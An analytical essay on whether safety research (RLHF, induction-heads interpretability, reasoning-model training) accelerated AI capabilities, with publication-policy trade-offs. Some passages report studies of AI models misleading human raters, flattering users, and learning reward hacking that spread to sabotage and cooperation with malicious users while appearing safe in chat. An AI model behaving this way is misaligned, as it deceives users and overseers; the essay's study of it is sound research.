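In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader objected that if others would have done the same work, the safety researchers' contribution was neutral at best. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. He is right, but early RLHF gave companies a head start on products as well as giving safety researchers a head start on better methods.

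Safety researchers may not have gained much from RLHF. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about 100 times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. He considers this the strongest argument against the work's impact, since researchers could have worked on something else until stronger models arrived.

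He also argues that leaving capabilities latent is dangerous. If nobody trains models to be useful, people underestimate them for longer, and progress may jump when someone does. In a forum exchange soon afterwards, he suggested that making AI look a year more advanced might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because other drivers of progress, such as the supply of chips, also take time. Safety research would lose a year now and regain half a year later, which would break even if time close to the arrival of dangerous systems is twice as valuable as time now.

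But Christiano thought that faster progress had probably become harmful overall around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. InstructGPT and ChatGPT came later, so this argument reduces the harm of speeding them up without making it a benefit.

*What just happened?*, a critical history by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, challenges the argument more broadly. The argument assumes that something else will limit progress later, but safety researchers have given similar reasons for speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness. That leaves hardware as the main limit, which looks less dependable given that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. This is a good objection to speeding up AI in general, but a weaker one to Christiano's narrower point that RLHF is a fairly obvious idea, which companies could adopt quickly once they had a reason to.

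The critics' main argument is that RLHF made chatbots profitable. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted his defence, attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He also pointed out that the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF training was Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow is a partial counterexample, but Geoffrey Irving, one of its senior researchers, had led OpenAI's early work on human feedback for language models. The early adopters therefore provide little evidence that a group unconnected to OpenAI would have set up RLHF training at the same time.

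Christiano gave more credit to ChatGPT's conversational interface and free access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offers some support for this in the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. He recalled that outside developers had access to the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before the launch, and that OpenAI kept urging them to build a chatbot with it. But OpenAI had released InstructGPT in January 2022, ten months before the launch. If Altman meant models of that kind, they had already been trained with human feedback. His account shows that this training wasn't enough to create a hit product, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have made one without it.

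InstructGPT's famous result doesn't settle the matter either, because the headline comparison was with the original GPT-3 and so doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of training on examples of good answers. *What just happened?* mistakenly treats the larger model in that comparison as one already trained on such examples. Simpler methods also helped. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

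A closer test compares two models that OpenAI released in 2022, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with a reward model. Christiano saw a real but modest difference between them, though their training data may also have differed.

Habryka's best counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted some users in February 2023. He took it as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't commercially viable. However, another forum user had only guessed that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, and one reply in the thread argued that Microsoft had simply trained the model badly. Another commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers modestly and does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. That seems plausible, and it would explain why a company might need RLHF to release a model whose average answers were already good enough.

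### How much sooner powerful AI might arrive

Christiano and Habryka ended up much closer than their opening positions suggested. The table gives their rough guesses of how much sooner powerful AI will arrive.

| Who made the estimate | Cause | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
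| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka had guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano found this absurd until he learned that Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200–500 billion in 2023. Both considered a 2–5% increase reasonable. Habryka's estimate was still larger because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards building very powerful AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

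Both estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of that effect. If Habryka is right that RLHF caused at least half of the effect, his estimate for the method is at least 4–8 weeks. Both men also made their guesses in early 2023, before most of the investment boom.

In a forum comment about safety research in general, one writer estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The writer appears to be Christiano, since a reply credits them with the early work on human feedback. The estimate therefore isn't independent support for his defence.

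The reasoning is that adding 10% more capability researchers might speed up progress by only 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers would have less effect because they aren't trying to speed anything up. A 1% speedup over ten years is about five weeks. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks for ChatGPT alone would exceed that, while Christiano's estimate of 1–4 weeks would fit within it.

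But the estimate is a guess about an average, and one unusually useful method could account for most of the total. The reply argues that human feedback was such a method. Christiano answered that when people concerned about safety sped up AI, they did so mostly by deliberately building bigger models, especially GPT-3.

*What just happened?* makes this distinction harder to maintain. It reports that Dario Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values with the people giving it feedback. Irving recalled that when the team struggled to get models to follow instructions, it decided to make the models stronger. Christiano reportedly opposed this strategy. If the needs of human feedback research helped to justify GPT-3, some of the acceleration from GPT-3 should also be attributed to RLHF, and "a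 few days" is probably too low an estimate for the research programme as a whole.

### How well preference training works as a safety method

The benefit of RLHF depends on whether it makes catastrophe less likely or only makes models more pleasant to use. More recent evidence suggests that it works well on behaviour that people can easily judge and much less well on behaviour that is harder to judge.

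Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), giving people a few minutes to check each answer. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People mistook wrong answers for correct ones more often than before, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. The robot hand had fooled its raters in a similar way in 2017.

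In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People like flattery, so a system that learned only from their approval would tend to flatter them.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. After RLHF on ordinary chat requests, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own.

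The researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. RLHF also worked better when it covered more varied situations, which suggests that some of the failure came from gaps in the training. Still, a developer that tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that it was safe.

If the good behaviour RLHF produces persuades a developer to give the model more freedom, that is a form of risk compensation. Christiano argues that RLHF doesn't hide problems in a way that matters, because researchers can still train models without it and companies would otherwise use cruder fixes. His argument is reasonable for research, but less reassuring when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

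### Counting RLHF as diffusion

OpenAI had little exclusive use of the method. Its researchers published the basic technique in 2017 and published work applying it to language models from 2019. Anthropic released its Claude chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT, and Meta released Llama 2-Chat within eight months. OpenAI kept a large lead in users for much longer, but mostly because it had launched the first hugely popular chatbot. The selection effect from access to the method was therefore probably small, and most of the method's direct effect came from every developer using it.

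In the hypothetical example from the opening section, the careful leader and its rivals have even odds of winning, and the rivals are four times as dangerous. Suppose that, in this example, losing a year of safety research raises each developer's chance of catastrophe by 10%. Losing 16 weeks then raises it by about 3%, and losing four weeks by less than 1%.

If RLHF makes every developer safer, it needs to cut each one's chance of catastrophe by only about 3% to offset the largest estimate in the table. That seems achievable even for a flawed method. But if rivals gain only helpfulness from it, and helpfulness does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, the leader's chance has to fall by about 15%. The evidence from 2025 makes it harder to assume a reduction that large.

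RLHF could also have had an indirect selection effect by drawing new competitors into the race. In the example, shifting 2.5 percentage points of the chance of winning from the leader to its rivals does as much harm as losing 16 weeks. Christiano suggested that new entrants probably mattered more than the lost time. Habryka worried especially about Google and Microsoft, which he considered much less careful than the leading labs. Another commenter thought that large companies might support regulation that slowed everyone down, so the direction of this effect is uncertain. Neither Christiano nor Habryka tried to estimate its size.

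If new entrants did most of the harm, the launch of ChatGPT is more to blame than the publication of RLHF. The method had been public for five years without starting a rush to build chatbots. Anthropic had also trained a similar assistant before ChatGPT came out and used it for research without drawing much attention to it.

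## Interpretability: from a safety finding to new architectures

RLHF reached careless developers because it made chatbots easier to sell. Interpretability research, the study of what trained models do internally, has no such obvious market. But someone who understands why a model works may be able to build a better one. The best documented example began with a discovery at Anthropic about how language models repeat patterns.

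### How a model continues a pattern

Most language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a news story mentions "Amara Okafor" and later repeats "Amara", the induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next, even if that name never appeared in training.

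The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which labels each token with the token before it. "Okafor" therefore carries a label showing that it followed "Amara". When the model reaches the second "Amara", the induction head finds the token with that label and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. This ability lets a user teach a model a task by giving it a few examples. The Anthropic team measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text with how well it predicted the 50th.

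The team studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the mechanism in large models as more complex but based on the same principle.

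Olsson and colleagues did this work for safety reasons. They hoped that reverse-engineering models would help people find and fix dangerous behaviour, and they thought that studying one sudden change closely might help explain how other abilities, including harmful ones, could appear abruptly.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length. Safety researchers would like to make similar forecasts for dangerous abilities, but such forecasts could also help a company plan a cheaper training run.

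### From a recall test to a new layer

Attention compares each token in a text with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so the computation grows almost in proportion to length. By 2022 these models did well on audio and other signals but predicted language less accurately than transformers.

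In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the induction head test, a special marker appears in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and then a letter, and must give the number paired with that letter. They chose these tests because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve such tasks explains most in-context learning.

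| Two-layer model | Induction head test | Associative recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |
| H3 (the new design) | 100% | 99.8% |

From these failures, Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state-space models lacked two abilities. They couldn't reliably remember a token that came after a particular event, and they couldn't compare tokens in different parts of the text. The team designed a layer called H3 to do both:

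output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, ⊙ is multiplication, and each SSM is a state-space model. Suppose the text contains "a 2" and later another "a". The shift model keeps the last few tokens, so it still holds "a" when "2" arrives. The inner multiplication uses this to pass "2" to the diagonal model, which can store it for the rest of the text. The outer multiplication outputs "2" when the current token is "a".

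The shift model does the same job as the earlier head in Anthropic's two-head mechanism. Fu and colleagues draw this parallel in an appendix, where they sketch how attention would solve the recall test and note that the first attention layer approximates a shift. They also say that research into the mechanisms of transformers informed both H3's design and their choice of tests.

But much of their design came from other sources. They credit linear attention (an approximation of attention that needs less computation) and the gates in older recurrent networks, and the associative recall test dates from 2016. Induction heads mainly helped them diagnose the weakness and check that they had fixed it.

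### How much H3 gained

Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. They also tried hybrids with two attention layers and state-space layers for the rest.

| Design | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
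| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6. H3 without attention narrowed the gap between state-space models and transformers from 3.4 points to 0.4, and the H3 hybrid beat the transformer by one point.

However, the Gated State Spaces hybrid did almost as well, although Gated State Spaces alone had barely beaten random guessing on the induction head test. Two attention layers can presumably handle the recall themselves, so H3's special design has less to add. The hybrid was also not a new idea, since the Gated State Spaces paper had already reported that adding attention helped. In these results, interpretability deserves much more credit for the better state-space layer than for the success of the hybrid.

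The pure H3 model was weaker than the 0.4-point gap suggests. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, it averaged 40.4 without examples in the prompt, compared with 50.8 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. The hybrid scored 53.9.

The larger hybrids kept an advantage. A 2.7-billion-parameter hybrid reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. That speedup came from using state-space layers in general. The team also needed a separate method for running these layers efficiently on graphics chips to train models this large.

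### Who ships hybrid models

A successor to H3 became a standard part of commercial models, though H3 itself did not. In December 2023, Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, and Albert Gu introduced Mamba, a state-space model that keeps or discards information depending on the current token. They adapted H3's basic block and tested Mamba on an induction head task, citing the Anthropic paper. There is therefore a documented line from the safety finding to several released models.

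| Developer and model | Release | Mix of layers | Link to induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, Jamba | March 2024 | 7 Mamba to 1 attention | Through Mamba, and cited directly |
| MiniMax, MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 7 linear attention to 1 attention | Resemblance only |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-H | Spring 2025 | Mostly Mamba-2, with a few attention layers | Through Mamba |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 3 Gated DeltaNet to 1 attention | Distant, since Gated DeltaNet modifies Mamba-2 |
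| IBM, Granite 4.0 | October 2025 | 9 Mamba-2 to 1 attention | Through Mamba |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 3 modified Gated DeltaNet to 1 attention | Distant |

AI21's researchers used the finding about induction heads to explain their design. They found that a version of their hybrid model without attention often answered in the wrong format, and suggested that it had trouble learning from examples in the prompt. They then found induction heads in the hybrid's attention layers. The later Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear drew mostly on earlier architectures. Developers still use recall tests, but these predate the discovery of induction heads.

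The design was still in use in 2026, in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. But MiniMax returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025, after finding that its less compute-intensive alternatives did worse on complex reasoning at larger scale.

The known adopters are mostly laggards that release their models' weights. Hybrids need less computing power to process long texts, which is especially valuable to a developer with fewer chips. They may therefore have narrowed the leaders' advantage slightly. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their best models, so the table doesn't establish whether the leaders benefited too. There is no public evidence that Anthropic gained any capability from its own discovery.

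Interpretability probably had only a small effect on capabilities here. Linear attention, gates and hybrids all existed before H3, and developers had a strong commercial reason to make long texts cheaper to process. Similar models would probably have appeared without the induction heads paper, perhaps a little later.

### The argument over publishing

H3 attracted attention from safety researchers soon after it appeared, and helped to prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Hobbhahn and Chan argue that whether to publish a finding depends on how much it helps alignment compared with how much it helps capabilities. A finding can help capabilities directly, by motivating someone else's work, as happened with H3, or by giving engineers better tools for testing and debugging. They report that induction heads were a core motivation for two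 capability papers, as the researchers involved confirmed.

They recommend caution with foundational findings, because these can greatly change how people build models. Methods that only detect something inside a model seem less risky, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. By this standard, Anthropic should have thought carefully before publishing on induction heads. But it could not have used the standard to work out what to look for, because the paper explained transformers and the documented benefit went to a competing design.

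Publishing also helps newcomers join the field, gives academics the publications their careers depend on, and exposes mistakes. These benefits are easy to overlook when people ask only whether a paper helps capabilities. But nobody can take back a published idea. Hobbhahn and Chan also warn that a few findings probably account for most of the impact, so a run of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

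They mention that a capability gain could itself be good for safety if developers achieve it by understanding their models, because the resulting models may be easier to understand. H3 gives little support for this. Researchers can see which earlier tokens an attention head is using, which is how they can recognise an induction head. H3's state-space layers mix earlier tokens into a running summary, which is harder to read.

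Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he proposes a network of researchers from different organisations who would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance the capability frontier. He thought the field was not yet close to findings that would significantly advance capabilities, and that closing it too early would slow its growth. He might therefore have seen no need to keep induction heads secret.

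If such a network had kept the finding private, it could have closed this route to H3, but it would also have kept the finding from outsiders such as Muşat and colleagues at ETH Zürich. A reader replying to Soares argues that secrecy does even more harm than this suggests, because interpretability depends on tools, and tools improve when thousands of people use them. That reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for widely used tools that let everyone look inside their models. The H3 case doesn't test this trade, because Fu and colleagues built a new architecture from an idea in the paper rather than using a tool to inspect their models for danger.

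Another reply is that interpretability has had almost no effect on capabilities. In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, one reader wrote that none of the advances credited to interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models or kept their advantage as models grew. The reader appears to be Chan, since he recalls discussing H3 with Hobbhahn before they wrote their post. He thought H3 should change people's views only slightly.

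This claim looks weaker now that Mamba's descendants are in commercial use, though the documented examples still don't include the most capable models. The early record is also a poor guide to what better interpretability would do. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest the field may have had little effect on capabilities because it wasn't yet good enough to have much effect on anything. As training runs become more expensive, developers may also rely less on trial and error and look harder for explanations.

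*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues that interpretability has already led to real improvements, and cites H3 as one example. The measurements support this when H3 is compared with earlier state-space models, where perplexity fell from 24.0 to 21.0. The support is weaker for hybrids, where H3's perplexity was only 0.2 lower than that of Gated State Spaces.

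Potts, who defends interpretability research, also concedes that it has not come close to making AI safer. He attributes the safety gains so far mostly to testing models' behaviour, adjusting their training and designing the surrounding software well. For example, people noticed GPT-4o's flattery from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI corrected it without analysing the model's internal mechanisms.

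If Potts is right on both points, developers have used some of interpretability's benefits for capabilities, while most of its benefits for safety remain a hope. H3 suggests why methods too weak to improve safety might still improve capabilities. A rough understanding of attention was enough to give the team a useful test for a new design, and they could try the design to see if it worked. Catching a model that is hiding its intentions would require a much more reliable understanding, and a mistake might go unnoticed.

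Researchers could also reduce the problem by choosing different projects. One commenter on the H3 post recommends studying models' values specifically, so that any practical use is more likely to serve safety. Another replies that narrow projects may miss dangers nobody has thought of. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the induction heads paper, cites induction heads as an example of the direct capability effects that concern him. He still opposes secrecy, and thinks the choice of research matters more than the rules for publishing it.

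### Comparing the ways to release a finding

| Option | Who gains | Who loses | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Every developer, academics and other outside safety researchers | A careful developer that could have used the finding alone | There is nothing left to leak |
| Delayed publication | The originator and anyone it briefs early | Outside researchers, who start late, and academics who need publications | Staff change jobs, or others rediscover it |
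| Trusted network | Safety researchers in the network | Newcomers, academics without contacts, and people exposed to careless developers' systems | Members mention it to colleagues who build models |
| Safety part alone | Developers and auditors who can use it | Outside researchers who can't check or improve the method | Readers work out the rest from what is public |

The larger the capability effect, the more the safety part must reduce risk for full publication to be the better choice. In the opening section's invented example of a careful leader and more dangerous rivals, suppose the alternative to publication is a network in which only the leader uses the safety part and nobody uses the capability part. If the capability part, once published, would raise every developer's chance of catastrophe by 10%, the safety part must cut each developer's chance by about 11% for publication to be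 better. If the capability effect is 1%, a cut of about 1.2% is enough.

This assumes that the rivals adopt the safety part. If they ignore it, publishing the method can still be better than keeping it private, but only if outside researchers improve it. With a 1% capability effect, a method that would have cut the leader's risk by 10% if kept private would have to cut it by about 15% after publication. An improvement that large is plausible for a rough new tool that many people will use, but less so for a finding that nobody has yet turned into a tool.

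A delay in publishing gives the originator time to build safeguards before others use the findings that improve capabilities. If the originator does nothing with that time, the delay mostly holds back outside researchers, as a company's commercial embargo on a paper can. H3 appeared nine months after the induction heads paper, and Jamba two years after it. A one-year delay might have slowed this line of work by at most a year, and probably less, since researchers had other reasons to improve state-space models. Anthropic would also have had to delay an earlier paper, from December 2021, that described induction heads.

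A trusted network could last longer, but only if its members can keep their promise, which is difficult when some of them work for AI developers. A researcher who knows why models need to recall earlier tokens can't easily ignore it when a colleague asks why a new design is failing, and the useful part of the finding fits in one sentence. Agreed security rules helped American and Russian weapons scientists share some knowledge without revealing warhead designs, but those designs are much easier to recognise as secret than a passing remark about recall.

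Publishing only the safety part would not have worked for induction heads. The recall test that helped Fu and colleagues is little more than a definition of what an induction head does, so any useful account of the safety finding would have included it. Publishing only the safety part works better for a detector, such as a tool that flags signs of deception inside a model, because a developer could release the tool without the research that explains how the model works.

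But publishing a detector can make it less useful. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that developers might train their models against public tests until the models pass, while other forms of deception remain. They recommend keeping some tests in reserve. An outside evaluator could run those tests for every developer, including careless ones, without sharing the method. The evaluator would need access to the models' internals, which developers may be reluctant to give.

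## Reasoning models: how long a private method stays private

Anthropic published its work on induction heads, but OpenAI kept its method for training reasoning models private. These models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a working method of its own.

### Learning to reason from checkable answers

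RLHF needs a reward model because nobody can look up whether an answer is helpful. But for tasks like maths problems with known solutions or coding problems with tests, a developer can replace the reward model with an automatic check.

Training starts with an ordinary language model, which writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, and then gives a final answer. The reward depends on the answer, and training makes the whole response more likely if the answer was right and less likely if it was wrong. Habits that tend to lead to right answers therefore become more common.

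*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one version in detail. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and each receives a reward r. Training then favours or discourages a response according to how it compares with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for a right answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already solves some of the problems occasionally.

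DeepSeek's responses grew longer during training. The model began to check its steps and try other approaches, although DeepSeek hadn't trained it on examples of how to do this. (Its earlier training text did include a lot of mathematics and code.)

Training a reasoning model is dual-use because it makes the model better at mathematics, programming and science, and also produces a written record that overseers can search for signs of misbehaviour. Because the reward depends on the answer, training puts little direct pressure on the model to make its written reasoning look innocent.

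### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced its o1 model and released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that o1 was trained with reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, and showed that accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think about each question. It didn't describe the algorithm or the training data. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning and showed users only a summary, a decision it said it made after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning.

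DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November. Alibaba followed within days and Google in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, along with its weights and a paper on how to train it. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published a similar method the same day. Anthropic and xAI had released reasoning models by the end of February.

DeepSeek disclosed its algorithm, its reward rules, many of its settings and the order of its training stages, but not its full training data. It first trained a model called R1-Zero using only rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, a reward for keeping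 to one language, and training for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |

Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little. Newer models have long since passed these scores, but at the time R1 scored about as well as a model whose method was still secret.

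R1 owed a lot to DeepSeek's own published work. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the company had released in December 2024. The algorithm that compares responses within a group came from a paper that DeepSeek researchers had published in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek probably learned from the announcement that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth the expense.

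### Measuring the exclusivity period

How long OpenAI had the method to itself depends on what counts as an equivalent. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after o1 was announced. At the other extreme, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared models on tests that were popular at the time and found that R1 began 12.1 points behind, and that no open-weight model caught up with o1-preview until May 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it didn't fully catch up.

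| What ends the exclusivity period | Time since o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Anthropic reproduces the method internally (rumour) | About 2 weeks |
| DeepSeek shows a preview of a reasoning model | 10 weeks |
| DeepSeek publishes R1 and its method | Just over 4 months |
| An open-weight model matches o1-preview on the composite test | 8.5 months |

The relevant range for how long the method took to spread is two weeks to four months, because the 8.5 months also include the time DeepSeek needed to improve its model after it had a working method.

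The starting date is uncertain too, because OpenAI was using the method before it announced o1. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. Reuters later described the reasoning work as a continuation of that project. If the method dates from then, OpenAI had it to itself for about a year before DeepSeek's preview.

Rivals caught up within months of the announcement, which suggests that the most valuable secret was that the approach worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. To protect such a method, a developer may have to hide the product as well, and few companies can afford to do that for long.

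### Why open-weight lags measure something else

People often use the lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones to estimate how long a method stays secret. Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind wasn't clearly better. The time since that date is the lag. It averaged four months between January and May 2026, or six under a stricter test that requires the open model to have the higher estimated score. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

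The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models on hacking tasks at 4–7 months in mid-2026, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, on which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar figure of 6–7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

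Neither organisation was trying to measure how long it takes to copy one method. A model's score also depends on its developer's chips, data and many other methods. DeepSeek could know exactly how to train a reasoning model and still trail OpenAI because it had less computing power. The comparison also leaves out closed rivals such as Anthropic and Google, which may have copied the method first.

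The lag can stay the same even if every secret leaks, as long as the leaders keep developing new methods. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others then work out how it did it. OpenAI had already announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before DeepSeek released R1.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates two questions that a single lag can hide. One is how long ago the leader was as capable as the laggard is now, which Epoch AI and AISI estimate. The other is how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's current level. A developer deciding whether to keep a secret needs the answer to the second question, but that requires a forecast.

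The published lags may also be too short. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, and Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their best models. A model can catch up in some abilities but not others. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive put China 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. But tests by British and American government institutes found K3 well behind those models on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

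### How the method spread

DeepSeek may have discovered its method largely independently. It had its own algorithm, and Cloutier and colleagues point out that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models think for longer. Moonshot's paper supports this explanation because it came out on the same day as DeepSeek's, so neither company could have learned from the other's paper, though both had seen the announcement of o1.

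Staff movement probably mattered more among American companies. No public evidence shows that anyone took OpenAI's method to DeepSeek. Epoch AI points out that researchers move in both directions, and that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. The companies with the most computing power can therefore gain as much knowledge from hiring as they lose when staff leave.

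DeepSeek's publication of R1 made the method available to everyone. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle for about $30. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, not far below R1, although one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

The leader could not prevent this. Once several rivals have a method, it stays private only until one of them publishes it. A laggard has good reasons to publish, since doing so can attract users and talented staff, and the laggard has no lead to protect.

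Some leading labs have responded by publishing less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former employees, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One source said the company had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

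If rivals can rediscover a method in four months, a six-month embargo on publishing it mostly holds back outsiders. The embargo protects the method better if the company also keeps quiet about what the method achieves, as OpenAI did before September 2024.

### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can also copy a capability without learning the method behind it, by training on a rival model's answers. This is usually called distillation. OpenAI made it harder with o1 by hiding the raw reasoning, so users could collect only summaries and final answers.

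In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. In an expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages in its data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't deliberately included such text in the final phase of training the base model. This reply covers the base model's data but not every later stage of training. Still, R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error against an automatic check, so copied answers could explain a good starting point much better than they explain the new method.

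A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the broader accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures come from a competitor of the accused companies. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when developers apply it to their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) places the dispute within a longer argument about where standard practice ends and fraud begins.

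If the allegation is accurate, Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, compared with about 4 billion in the examples DeepSeek used for its smaller models. The Epoch AI author guesses that training on a leader's outputs could reduce the computing a laggard needs severalfold, but not enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. The laggard would still need its own reinforcement learning to do well on a wide range of tasks.

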